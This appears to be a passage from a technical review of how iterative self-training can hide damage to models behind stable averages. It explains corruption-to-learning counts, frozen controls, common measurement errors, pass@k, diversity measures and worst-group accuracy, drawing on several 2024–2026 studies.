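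In a later survey of public results, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that in 145 of 1,707 evaluations, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In half of these 145, more than 7% of the items had switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and tested it on four other tasks. On average, it lost 3.56% of the items and gained 3.61%.

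### The item-level record

A language model that samples its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, whereas an image classifier gives nearly the same answer each time it sees an image. Xu and colleagues therefore have the model answer each problem k = 128 times in every round and record the share of correct answers as the problem's solve rate.

They then classify each problem as solved or unsolved. A single threshold at 0.5 would be a poor choice, because a problem with a true solve rate of 0.5 would keep crossing it by chance. Their rule has two thresholds:

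- the problem becomes solved if its solve rate is at least ½ + z√(1/(4k));
- it becomes unsolved if its solve rate is below ½ − z√(1/(4k));
- otherwise it keeps its classification from the previous round.

The square root is the largest standard error that a solve rate based on k answers can have. With z = 2 and k = 128, the thresholds are 0.59 and 0.41. A problem with solve rates of 0.62, 0.55, 0.47 and 0.38 in rounds 0 to 3 stays solved until round 3, when its rate falls below 0.41. With only four answers per problem, the thresholds would be 1 and 0, so almost no problem could change status.

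Round 0 has no previous classification, so the rule uses a threshold of 0.5 for that round. A problem that starts at 0.52 therefore counts as solved, and a drop to 0.40 then counts as a loss, even though a change of 0.12 is less than two standard errors of the difference.

A problem is learned if it was unsolved in round 0 and is solved in the final round, and corrupted if the reverse is true. The summary figure is

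corruption-to-learning ratio = problems corrupted / problems learned.

Here is a case with 1,000 problems:

| | Solved in final round | Unsolved in final round |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in round 0 | 640 | 60 |
| Unsolved in round 0 | 60 | 240 |

The model solves 700 problems both times, but it has corrupted 60 and learned 60. It has lost 8.6% of the problems it used to solve, and the ratio of corrupted to learned problems is 1. The ratio would also be 1 if the model had corrupted five and learned five, so it means little without the counts. It is undefined if the model learns nothing.

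McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two models on the same items, would miss these changes because it tests only whether losses outnumber gains. With 60 of each, it would show no evidence of change. In the most extreme case in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compression broke 34 of 198 answers and repaired another 34, and McNemar's test gave p = 1.

The more useful comparison is with the number of changes that would occur anyway. For multiple-choice questions answered once, Harmon and colleagues estimate this from accuracy alone. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among c options, the expected share of items lost by chance is

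(1 − old accuracy) / (c − 1) × (1 − new accuracy).

With four options and an accuracy of 70% both times, this is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. Guessing alone would then account for 30 of the 60 losses above and, by the same reasoning, 30 of the gains. The formula assumes that the model guesses afresh each time, but a self-trained model might repeat many of its earlier guesses. The formula would then overstate the losses due to chance.

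Xu and colleagues measure the number of false gains and losses directly with a frozen control, a copy of the round-0 model that gets no further training but is evaluated in the same way at every round. Any problem it appears to learn or corrupt is a measurement error. Each statistic's null is its value for this control. If the control corrupted 8 of the 1,000 problems and learned 10, most of the trained model's 60 losses would be real. If it corrupted 55, there would be little evidence of any real loss.

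Research on compression now uses a similar control. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work that counts only the flips beyond those caused by restarting the model, changing the software that runs it or grouping requests differently.

### Three rounds of self-training on Qwen3-8B

Xu and colleagues applied this method to the two Qwen3-8B self-training loops described earlier: STaR, which filters answers against the known solution, and the majority-vote loop. Both loops trained only a small set of added weights.

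A third model learned from correct answers written by gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model. This third model was a positive control, because a stronger teacher should be able to add real ability, and a sound measurement should detect it.

Few problems in an ordinary test set are close enough to the thresholds to change classification. The researchers therefore ran the model eight times on each of 10,999 mathematics problems and kept 1,163 that it solved about half the time. Before training, they measured these again with 128 answers per problem, so that luck in the selection could not later appear as gains or losses.

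Learned and corrupted problems in this table are relative to round 0:

| Loop | Measure | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Mean solve rate | 55.0% | 59.0% | 59.1% | 60.6% |
| STaR | Learned | 0 | 83 | 123 | 149 |
| STaR | Corrupted | 0 | 48 | 98 | 106 |
| Majority vote | Mean solve rate | 55.0% | 58.6% | 60.5% | 59.0% |
| Majority vote | Learned | 0 | 57 | 119 | 145 |
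| Majority vote | Corrupted | 0 | 33 | 59 | 88 |

Over three rounds, STaR raised the model's mean solve rate by 5.6 percentage points, but the model lost 106 problems, about 15% of those it had solved at the start. The frozen control, evaluated the same number of times, typically lost 8 and gained 10.

The average rose in both loops but was nearly flat for part of each. Between rounds 1 and 2 of STaR, it changed by 0.1 points while corrupted problems rose from 48 to 98. In the majority-vote loop, it was 0.4 points higher in round 3 than in round 1, while corrupted problems rose from 33 to 88. The models also learned to solve other problems in these periods, so whether they got worse overall depends on which problems matter to the user.

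Most of these losses were too large to be noise around a threshold. Across 20 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, no problem's solve rate changed by more than 0.234. Solve rates fell by more than that on 58 of STaR's 106 corrupted problems and 60 of the majority-vote loop's 88. Under a stricter rule that sets aside problems that start between the thresholds, the frozen control showed no changes, while STaR still corrupted 53 problems and the majority-vote loop 55.

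The counts miss changes that do not cross a threshold. For example, a problem whose solve rate falls from 95% to 65% still counts as solved. STaR's net gain of 43 problems is 3.7% of the set, less than the rise in the mean solve rate, so part of that rise must come from smaller changes.

### Seven measurement errors

Counting individual problems reveals more than an average does, but is easier to get wrong. Xu and colleagues describe seven errors that each led to a false conclusion in their own data.

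Judging each problem by a single answer can make an unchanged model seem to degrade. The frozen model answered the same 200 problems twice using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Nine problems counted as corrupted and six as learned, a ratio of 1.5. With 128 sampled answers per problem, one counted as corrupted and none as learned.

Greedy decoding is in principle deterministic, but it can give different answers to the same problem when a server processes several requests together, because the grouping slightly changes the arithmetic. One small difference can change the rest of a solution. On a geometry problem, two answers from the same model were identical for 1,523 characters, then diverged and ended in 180 and 120 degrees. Sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed results from 16 to 4 out of 200.

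A single greedy answer can also contradict the solve rate. One number theory problem counted as corrupted although the model solved it 89.8% of the time in both tests. An algebra problem counted as learned while its solve rate fell from 13.3% to 2.3%.

Another error concerns problems that the model could not solve before training. Researchers use these to test whether training adds new ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. The usual expansion statistic is the share of problems with no right answers in round 0 that have at least one right answer later. Even for the frozen model, it was 7 out of 25, or 0.280.

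A model that fails a problem in all 128 attempts may still be able to solve it. If its true solve rate is 1%, it has a 28% chance of failing every time. If it does, it still has a 72% chance of at least one success in the next 128 attempts. The problem is therefore likely to count as a new ability even if the model has not changed.

Requiring two right answers lowers the null to zero for that pair of tests, because all seven false expansions involved exactly one. But Xu and colleagues had 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model, and across all 110 ordered pairs of them the null was 0.058. That is higher than the majority-vote loop's result of 0.048 when it trained on the test problems themselves. Measuring a null only once is therefore also a mistake. With four evaluations, the estimate could still range from 0.022 to 0.098, and it took nine to get reliably within 0.02 of the value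 from all 11.

A limit on answer length can also make a model appear to have lost ability. The model trained on the larger model's answers copied their long-winded style and often reached the token limit before giving a final answer. Its average changed the least of the three models', from 55.0% to 54.6%, with 161 problems learned and 177 corrupted. Accuracy among the answers it finished rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, so the corrupted problems may not reflect hidden degradation. However, the rise may partly be because the model was more likely to run out of tokens on harder problems.

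Xu and colleagues exclude these corruption counts because the share of unfinished answers rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the accuracies they report, which imply that about 35% of answers were unfinished in round 3. If 65.3% of answers had no final result, overall accuracy could not have been above 34.7%. Even at about 35%, the share had at least doubled, which is enough to make the counts unreliable.

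Changes in answer format can cause similar trouble. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, where automatic grading could miss them. Some graders take the last number in a response when they cannot find a marked result, which can make matters worse. In one of Xu and colleagues' pilot tests, this rule supplied 78% of all answers. Its mistakes are close to random, so they create false gains and losses. A grader that is equally strict in every round does less harm.

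Item-level comparisons also need many more problems than comparisons of averages, because only problems near a threshold are likely to change. Xu and colleagues needed about 249 changed problems per loop to tell whether the two self-training loops differed in their share of corruptions. A pilot with 112 problems yielded 24, too few for a finding of no difference to be informative. The full set yielded 233 to 255 but required about 600,000 answers per loop.

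Other tests with few items can mislead in the same way. In a test with ten harmful requests, the researchers found that self-training lowered the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. With 50 requests, the effect disappeared. They then ran the larger test three times on the same majority-vote models and found changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. Only the −11.5-point change was statistically significant. They conclude that any real change was smaller than about 11 points, but they don't rule one out.

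The last error is to rely on one training run. These are the results of three runs per loop on the same 175 problems:

| Loop | Seed | Learned | Corrupted | Ratio | Change in mean solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 0 | 27 | 19 | 0.70 | +5.6 points |
| STaR | 1 | 23 | 17 | 0.74 | +5.6 points |
| STaR | 2 | 22 | 10 | 0.45 | +6.9 points |
| Majority vote | 0 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | +4.0 points |
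| Majority vote | 1 | 19 | 29 | 1.53 | −2.8 points |
| Majority vote | 2 | 18 | 24 | 1.33 | −1.0 points |

The changes in solve rate for seed 0 come from the full set. With only that seed, the majority-vote loop would have seemed less harmful than STaR, but with either of the other two alone it would have seemed more harmful. Resampling the problems does not reveal this uncertainty. For the majority-vote loop with seed 0, resampling gave an interval of 0.46 to 0.79, which excludes the results of both other seeds.

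The seed had an even larger effect when Xu and colleagues used the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning, which also makes the losing answers less likely. On hard competition problems, all three runs collapsed into endless repetition, after one, two and three rounds respectively. The vote's accuracy on the training problems can rise even as the model fails. In the run that collapsed after two rounds, it rose from 77.9% to 85.1% between rounds 1 and 2, while the share of unfinished test answers rose from 47% to 96%.

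### Testing each problem against a pooled baseline

Xu and colleagues replace the expansion statistic with a separate test for each problem. They combine all 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gives 1,408 answers per problem, and compare these with 128 answers from the trained model. Most of these evaluations required no extra work, because every training run begins with one.

The comparison uses Fisher's exact test. It assumes that training changed nothing and asks how likely the trained model would then be to get at least as many of the right answers as it did. Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem and the trained model solved it twice. If the two right answers fell at random among all 1,536 attempts, the chance that both would belong to the trained model is

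(128/1,536) × (127/1,535) ≈ 0.007.

For a single right answer, the chance is 0.083, so reasonable evidence of a change requires at least two right answers. If the untrained model had been evaluated only once, the trained model would need seven.

Testing many problems produces some low probabilities by chance, so the researchers set the cut-off to keep the expected share of detections that are false at or below 5%. To check how many detections the test would make without any training, they treated each evaluation of the untrained model in turn as if it came from a trained one. The test made no detections in any of the 11 cases.

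They applied the test to 60 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. For 22 of them, the untrained model had succeeded at most five times in 1,408 attempts. The model that learned from the larger one improved on 8 to 11 of these 22, depending on the seed, while no self-training loop improved on more than two. The larger model's greater overall benefit does not explain the difference, because even after allowing for it, learning from the larger model multiplied the odds of solving these rarely solved problems by nearly seven compared with STaR. Unfinished answers cannot explain the difference either, since they would only hide improvements.

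The result is inconclusive for the ten problems that the untrained model never solved. Across all seeds, training on the larger model's answers led to improvement on five of them and self-training on two, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.35). Xu and colleagues also write that no self-training loop produced more than one right answer to any of the ten. This conflicts with their table, which lists one improvement for STaR and one for a majority-vote run, because it takes more than one right answer to detect an improvement. Their estimate that self-training raised none of these solve rates above about 2.4% is therefore doubtful.

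The researchers use the test to find gains, but a developer could reverse it to find losses. If the untrained model solves a problem in 80% of 1,408 attempts and the model from a later round solves it in 62.5% of 128, the drop is far too large to be sampling noise. The two-threshold rule would still classify the problem as solved.

A calculation can sometimes replace the frozen control. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks which problems a model can solve at least once in 256 attempts, a measure closer to diversity, and calculates how many changes to expect by chance. Xu and colleagues found that such a calculation worked well for solve rates. It predicted three problems learned and four corrupted, and they measured four learned and three corrupted. It fails for greedy decoding, where it predicts no changes, although 18.9% of the 1,163 problems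 changed.

### Other models and other problem sets

All the trained models in this study come from one family, and the 1,163 problems are unusually easy to gain or lose, so the 15% loss is not an estimate for an ordinary test set. On 200 problems from the standard benchmark MATH-500, the majority-vote loop's average barely changed, from 83.2% to 83.0%. The loop learned three problems and corrupted two, while the frozen control typically learned none and corrupted one, so the flat average hid almost no detectable change. The 1,163 problems also come from a public training set that Qwen3-8B had probably seen, so some of the losses may be of memorised answers rather than reasoning.

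A study of weaker models found much greater damage. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, used the majority vote as a reward and tracked every problem. They count a problem as degraded if the model could solve it at first but became less accurate on it, and as learned only if it went from unsolvable to solvable. On MATH-500, the results depended strongly on the model:

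| Model | Degraded | Learned | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% → 89.1% |

These figures exaggerate the imbalance, because a problem can count as degraded more easily than as learned. They also lack a baseline from a frozen control. But the difference between models is large, and the voting rule helps explain it. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer wins a vote among 64 samples only about 4% of the time. Training then almost always rewards the wrong answer, which makes it even more likely to win the next vote. A stronger model initially gives the right answer most of the time on more problems, so the same process helps it.

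Lin and colleagues suggest tracking how often the answer with the most votes changes for each problem during training. In their experiments this rate rose, then fell as the votes settled, and accuracy dropped only afterwards. The measure needs no labels, but the rate also falls when the votes settle on right answers, so a fall alone does not indicate damage.

Xu and colleagues found no corruption when they trained on the AIME problems themselves, although they had expected the most corruption where the vote was least reliable. The vote was right only 26% to 30% of the time on these problems, but the model had solved only eight of them to begin with, which left few to corrupt. They now think corruption requires both unreliable labels and problems the model can already solve. That would make moderately capable models the most vulnerable, and would explain why their Qwen3-8B results changed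 with the seed while Lin and colleagues found consistent damage in a weaker model. Xu and colleagues have not tested this explanation on models of different strengths, and three rounds are too few to show whether the losses would level off or keep accumulating.

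## Diversity of outputs and of internal representations

A model can lose most of its ways of solving a problem and still solve it. The solve rate would not reveal this loss, because it counts correct answers without comparing how they were reached. Text and image generators can similarly lose unusual outputs while their typical outputs stay good.

### How rare outputs disappear

In Shumailov and colleagues' account of model collapse, the tails of the original distribution disappear. Random sampling is enough to cause this. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to a prompt are of an unusual kind, and each round trains only on 100 new samples. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 is of that kind, and a model that copies the frequencies in its data would then never produce it again. An answer that makes up half the samples has almost no chance of vanishing this way, so the average output looks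 as good as before.

Alemohammad and colleagues measured the quality and diversity of generated outputs separately, using precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated outputs that fall within the range of the real data, and recall is the share of real data that falls within the range of the generated outputs. If real photographs show ten dog breeds equally often and a generator makes perfect photographs of only six, its precision is 100% and its recall is 60%. They found that favouring typical outputs during sampling can preserve precision while recall falls.

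The earlier example of two normal curves behaves in the same way. If the range of each curve is the central interval that holds 95% of it, precision and recall within a class both start at 95%. After five rounds, precision has risen to 98.9% and recall has fallen to 87.1%, with no change in test error.

Recall can miss another kind of diversity loss, in which outputs still cover the whole range but cluster within it. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a series of image generators, the first on CIFAR-10 and each later one from scratch on only the previous model's images. Early models produced new images, but later ones mostly copied their training images. The generated images formed many tight clusters, although their overall range in a two-dimensional projection stayed fairly stable.

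To measure the bunching, Shi and colleagues estimated entropy from the distance between each image and its nearest neighbour in the same set. For a fixed number of images in d dimensions,

estimated entropy = constant + d × average logarithm of the nearest-neighbour distance.

Variance is a poor substitute for estimated entropy because it can rise when points cluster together. For example, the points 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 have a variance of 5.25, and each is 1 away from its nearest neighbour. The points 0, 0.1, 2.3, 2.4, 4.6, 4.7, 6.9 and 7 cover the same range in four tight pairs. Their variance is higher, at 6.6, but their nearest-neighbour distance is only 0.1, which lowers the estimated entropy by 2.3.

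In the experiments, the entropy of the training images correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of a novelty score, the average distance from a generated image to its nearest training image. Variance was much more weakly related to the score. Shi and colleagues conclude that falling entropy drives the copying. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because entropy and novelty are both measured using nearest-neighbour distances, and both would fall if the images became more tightly clustered.

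### Token entropy and repeated phrases

For text, the simplest measure of diversity is token entropy, the average over all positions of

−Σ p × ln p,

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.693, and a choice between tokens at 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.325.

Token entropy does not distinguish differences in wording from differences in content. An even choice between "big" and "large" adds 0.693 nats but barely changes the meaning. An even choice between two proofs at the first token adds the same amount, and if the model then writes 199 more tokens with certainty, the average entropy is only 0.003 nats per token.

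Distinct-n measures repetition in the finished text. It is the number of different n-grams (sequences of n words) divided by the total number of n-grams. "The cat and the cat and the dog" contains seven two-word sequences, four of them different, so its distinct-2 is 0.57. The score tends to fall as the amount of text grows, because common phrases recur. A developer therefore has to compare equal amounts of text from each round, especially if self-training changes the length of the answers.

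Distinct-n also gives little weight to how often each n-gram occurs. A concentration index accounts for frequency by squaring each n-gram's share of the text and adding the squares. If a text consists of 100 equally common n-grams, the index is 0.01, and if one n-gram makes up half the text, it is at least 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally common n-grams that would produce the same concentration.

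### Many attempts at the same problem

When answers can be checked, pass@k gives the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem with solve rate a, it equals 1 − (1 − a)^k. Putting a measured solve rate into this formula gives a result that is too low on average. The unbiased estimate uses n attempts, of which m are right:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no right answer. With two right answers in five attempts, 3 of the 10 possible pairs contain no right answer, so pass@2 is 0.70. The simple formula would give 1 − 0.6², or 0.64.

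The result for a test set is the average over its problems. Two models with the same pass@1 can therefore have very different results at larger k:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every problem 30% of the time | 30% | 97% | 100% |
| Always solves 30% of the problems and never the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If self-training turned the first model into one that always solves 35% of the problems and never the rest, pass@1 would rise by five percentage points, but pass@100 would fall from 100% to 35%. Test error based on one answer per problem would show only the improvement.

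At large k, a model can score well on pass@k through luck as well as ability. A model that guesses randomly among four options has a pass@16 of 99%, so the measure suits code and proofs better than multiple-choice questions. It also needs a frozen control, for the same reason as the expansion statistic discussed earlier.

### Five rounds of self-distillation on a coding model

*SPECTRUM* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop in which pass@k and the variety of correct programs diverged. In each of five rounds, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small coding model, wrote 16 programs for each of 291 short Python tasks, and the researchers trained it on all 4,656 programs, right or wrong. They also tested a modified loop called SPECTRUM.

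To measure variety, they compared the programs' syntax trees, which represent the structure of code without its formatting. The results come from 64 programs for each of 500 separate tasks:

| Measure | Round 0 | Round 5, plain loop | Round 5, SPECTRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 37.9% | 41.5% | 40.3% |
| pass@16 | 65.7% | 65.6% | 66.2% |
| pass@64 | 72.0% | 70.4% | 72.6% |
| Different correct structures among 64 programs | 12.8 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
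| Different structures among 4 correct programs | 3.36 | 2.86 | 3.14 |

In the plain loop, pass@1 rose and pass@64 fell, while pass@16 barely changed. The fall at pass@64 was 8 of the 500 tasks and could be noise. Variety fell much more, with a third fewer correct structures. The rise in pass@1 fits the sharpening described earlier, since a correct program that was already the most likely answer would become even more likely.

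The last row of the table is useful because a model can produce more correct structures simply by producing more correct programs. Let q_j be the share of a model's correct programs that have structure j. The expected number of different structures among b correct programs is

D_b = Σ_j (1 − (1 − q_j)^b).

A model that always uses the same structure has a D_4 of 1, and one that divides its correct programs evenly between two structures has a D_4 of 1.875. If both have the same solve rate on each task, they have the same pass@k at every k. Long and colleagues prove this in general, so even a complete pass@k curve can stay unchanged while variety disappears.

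SPECTRUM changes the model only while the model generates training data, and restores the original weights before training. It uses 50 reference solutions to find directions in two attention layers that have little effect on the model's loss, and weakens those directions by up to half. A simpler alternative, sampling at a high temperature with tight truncation, kept slightly more structures among 16 programs than SPECTRUM (3.71 versus 3.61), but lowered accuracy (pass@1) from 37.8% to 36.0%.

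The loss of variety did not appear on every other benchmark. On HumanEval+, another set of Python tasks, the plain loop's model produced 5.85 correct structures among 16 programs, compared with 5.77 in round 0. On 200 introductory tasks from the APPS benchmark, pass@1 barely changed (15.5% to 15.2%), but pass@16 fell from 41.5% to 35.5%. Most of this apparent hidden degradation could be measurement noise, because Long and colleagues measured a pass@16 of 36.5% in a separate evaluation of the untrained model on 200 APPS tasks.

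The study followed one training run per method, and its confidence intervals account only for the choice of tasks. Different syntax trees can also represent the same algorithm. Long and colleagues found that SPECTRUM kept clearly more syntax trees than a related method, but the difference in control flow, a coarser description of a program, was not statistically significant. Some of the lost variety may therefore be minor differences in how programs implement the same idea.

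### Fluent text with wrong facts

Diversity measures cannot replace accuracy tests, because text can stay fluent and varied while becoming factually wrong. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on encyclopedia text, with the previous model's continuations making up 25%, 50% or 100% of the data. They tested each version on 100 questions in each of five subjects.

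One study describes three stages of degradation. At first the model gives correct answers in the requested format. Then it keeps the format but gets more facts wrong, and finally it stops following instructions. The second stage began sooner when the training data contained more generated text. Entropy fell rapidly when all the training text was generated, but accuracy also declined when only 25% or 50% was. A factual test would detect the second stage, so only a developer who judges the model by its fluency or format would miss it.

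The prompt also affected when the model failed. With 50% generated text, the model failed by round 6 on US history questions when prompts included worked examples, but stayed above chance until about round 8 with short-answer prompts. A developer who changed the prompt between rounds could therefore mistake its effect for the effect of training. With 100 questions per subject, the standard error is about five percentage points at 50% accuracy, so the exact round in which each stage began is uncertain.

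Restricting the loop to text about world religions slowed the loss of accuracy on that subject from 0.84 to 0.05 percentage points per round. This suggests that the choice of text matters, as well as how much of it the model generated.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as a reason to screen data before training. Its label-free method compares a text collection with human writing on three statistics: vocabulary variety, the frequency of rare n-grams, and how much the text's predictability varies across three small language models. It combines these statistics using a Mahalanobis distance, the measure used earlier for OOD detection.

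Combining the measures did not help in the main test by Myakala and colleagues, which used 36 small collections with known shares of repetitive, hand-written text. Vocabulary variety alone had a rank correlation of 0.969 with the true share, compared with 0.930 for the combined score. They did not test text from a recursive loop, so there is no evidence yet that the score tracks degradation from round to round.

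Their results on false alarms are more useful. Legal and clinical writing is naturally repetitive, so the researchers fitted the score separately for each type of text. When they set the threshold using the same 15 documents they had used for fitting, it flagged 21% of clean legal and clinical samples instead of the intended 5%. A threshold set using 100 separate documents flagged about 4%. These samples came from templates, but the same precaution makes sense for a self-training loop, where a developer can fit a diversity score on some round-0 outputs and set its alarm threshold on others.

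### Effective rank and the log-determinant

Word counts treat two paraphrases as different and two uses of a common phrase as the same. To compare meaning more directly, a developer can use a separate model to turn each output into an embedding, a list of m numbers. If v_i is the embedding of output i, the m × m Gram matrix is

G = Σ_i v_i v_iᵀ.

Its eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_m measure how far the embeddings extend in m perpendicular directions. Two common summaries are

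log-determinant = Σ_j ln λ_j

effective rank = exp(−Σ_j p_j ln p_j), where p_j = λ_j / Σ_i λ_i.

The effective rank is roughly the number of directions that the outputs use. The log-determinant is more sensitive to directions that have almost disappeared, and also changes if all the embeddings shrink. An example with four directions shows the difference:

| Change | Eigenvalues | Log-determinant | Effective rank |
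|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| One direction almost disappears | 1.333, 1.333, 1.333, 0.001 | −6.0 | 3.0 |
| One direction dominates | 3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −5.6 | 1.4 |
| All directions shrink | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −5.5 | 4.0 |

The last three rows have similar log-determinants for quite different reasons, so it helps to report both measures. Neither needs labels, and both also work on a model's internal features. Yang and colleagues applied a measure of this kind and found that a tissue classifier used only about five feature dimensions. For outputs, the developer has to keep the embedding model the same in every round. If the self-trained model computed the embeddings, a change in its features could look like a change in what it writes.

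### Restarting from the base model or continuing from the last round

*SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used the log-determinant to compare two loops over 50 rounds. Both used OPT-125M, a small language model, and 1,000 passages of technical documentation. In each round, the current model wrote a continuation of every passage, and these continuations were the only training data for the next model. One loop restarted from the base model each round, while the other continued from the previous round's weights.

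After every round, the model answered a fixed set of prompts several times, and a frozen encoder turned each answer into 384 numbers. Because the determinant grows with the number of answers n, Gu and colleagues track

ln det(G + δI) − m × ln n,

where I is the identity matrix and the small constant δ keeps the result finite if a direction disappears completely. These are the changes from round 0:

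| Round | Restart from base model | Continue from previous weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −139 | −127 |
| 10 | −150 | −589 |
| 20 | −136 | −1,223 |
| 35 | −159 | −305 |
| 42 | −152 | −2,192 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

Dividing these numbers by 384 shows that, by round 50, the typical (geometric mean) eigenvalue had fallen by about a third in the restarting loop and by about 98% in the continuing loop.

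Gu and colleagues describe the decline in the restarting loop as gradual, but nearly all of it happened in the first five rounds. The two loops were almost level after those five rounds, so a five-round experiment would not have found the difference between them. In the continuing loop, the change varied greatly in later rounds. It was −1,323 in round 34, −305 in round 35 and −1,285 in round 36, so a comparison based on any single round could mislead.

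The comparison does not isolate the effect of inheriting weights, because by round 50 the continuing model was 250 passes of training beyond the base model and the restarting model only five. A third loop that continued training on real text for 250 passes would help show how much of the loss came from the generated data.

Simpler text measures changed in the same direction but by different amounts. Distinct-2 fell from 0.731 to 0.334 in the restarting loop and from 0.715 to 0.254 in the continuing one. By round 50, the concentration index matched that of a text with only about 75 equally common phrases in the restarting loop and 10 in the continuing loop, compared with about 10,000 at the start of both. In the continuing loop, the log-determinant fell sharply before this concentration became severe, which suggests that it could give an earlier warning.

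Gu and colleagues also calculate a cautious upper bound for when a developer can analyse only some of the outputs. This bound is a poor warning sign on its own, because in the continuing loop it rose by 1,921 in round 19, just as diversity was collapsing, and ended only 2.4 below its starting value.

### What self-training keeps and what it forgets

*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) explains mathematically why some directions disappear before others. The analysis covers linear regression with more features (p) than training examples (n). The first model learns from noisy labels. In each later round, the developer draws n new inputs, labels them with the current model and fits a new model to those labels.

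With fewer examples than features, many models fit the labels perfectly, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest coefficients. The new model keeps only the part of the old model that lies in the directions covered by the new inputs. If inputs vary widely along some direction, a new sample almost always covers it. Noise from the original labels is spread over all directions, so each round removes some of it, and weak but real signals are lost in much the same way.

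Let s be the variance of the inputs along a direction, where an ordinary direction has a variance of 1, and let τ = p/n − 1. By round t, the share of the true signal that remains along that direction is

(s / (s + τ))^(t + 1).

The exponent is t + 1 because the first fit already loses some signal. The table applies Wu and colleagues' formulas to a case with twice as many features as examples, so τ is 1. The true signal is equally large in a strong direction (s = 50) and a weak one (s = 2), and the original labels have noise variance 2.

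| Round | Strong signal kept | Weak signal kept | Error from lost signal | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 67% | 0.24 | 2.48 |
| 1 | 96% | 44% | 0.69 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 94% | 30% | 1.16 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 92% | 20% | 1.58 | 1.95 |

The rest of the error comes from noise and shrinks every round. Between rounds 1 and 3, total error hardly changes, but the model loses more than half of its remaining weak signal. Stopping at round 2, where total error is lowest, would not prevent the loss, because the model would already have lost 70% of the weak signal.

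The theory assumes that every round uses new inputs without a confidence filter and that the loop never returns to the true labels. If there are at least as many examples as features, refitting recovers the old model exactly. Wu and colleagues also ran a self-training loop with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. With moderate label noise, test error fell and then rose, as the theory predicts. They did not measure which features the network lost, so the theory's predictions about feature loss remain untested for deep networks.

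### When low diversity is harmless

If a question has one right answer and the user wants a single response, the ideal model always gives that answer, so its entropy is zero and its pass@100 equals its pass@1. Entropy also falls when a model stops making mistakes. A model that splits its probability evenly among one right answer and nine wrong ones has an entropy of 2.30 nats over answers, which drops to zero if it learns to give only the right one. For tasks with checkable answers, D_b avoids treating this improvement as a loss of diversity by counting variety only among correct answers.

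Variety is more valuable when a system can generate many answers and pick a good one, as a coding system can by running tests. It also matters when users want several ideas, or when the outputs will be used to train the next model. A model that is good enough to deploy may therefore be a poor source of data for another round of self-training.

Higher diversity is not always better. A text of random words would have a distinct-2 close to 1, so developers need a measure of quality to interpret a change in diversity.

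## Accuracy on shifted data, rare groups and behaviours outside the test set

The most direct way to find damage that test error misses is to test the model on something else, such as data from another source, a rare kind of input, or requests it should refuse.

Accuracy under shift, unlike OOD detection, is the share of correct answers on data that come from a different distribution but still belong to the model's task. For example, a road sign classifier could be tested on photographs of known signs in a new country.

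Worst-group accuracy applies the same idea within one test set. The developer divides the items into groups, such as weather conditions or levels of difficulty, and computes the share of right answers a_g in each group g:

worst-group accuracy = the smallest a_g.

Overall accuracy is Σ_g w_g × a_g, where w_g is the group's share of the data, so a small group has little influence on it. Suppose 2% of the road sign photographs show snow, and a round of self-training costs the model 30 percentage points on them:

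| Photographs | Number | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without snow | 4,900 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| With snow | 100 | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| All | 5,000 | 94.7% | 94.1% |

The average falls by 0.02 × 30, or 0.6 points. If the two measurements are independent, that is about 1.3 standard errors of the difference, which could easily be noise. The fall within the group is nearly five standard errors.

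Because worst-group accuracy is a minimum, it is biased downwards when groups are small. Twenty groups of 50 items, each with a true accuracy of 80%, would have a worst-group accuracy of about 69% by chance alone. The group with the lowest accuracy may also change from round to round. A developer therefore needs to define the groups before the loop starts and track each one.

### Higher scores and harder problems

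In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) gave an early warning that iterative self-training can raise a language model's benchmark score while its other abilities decline. They called this "self-improvement reversal".

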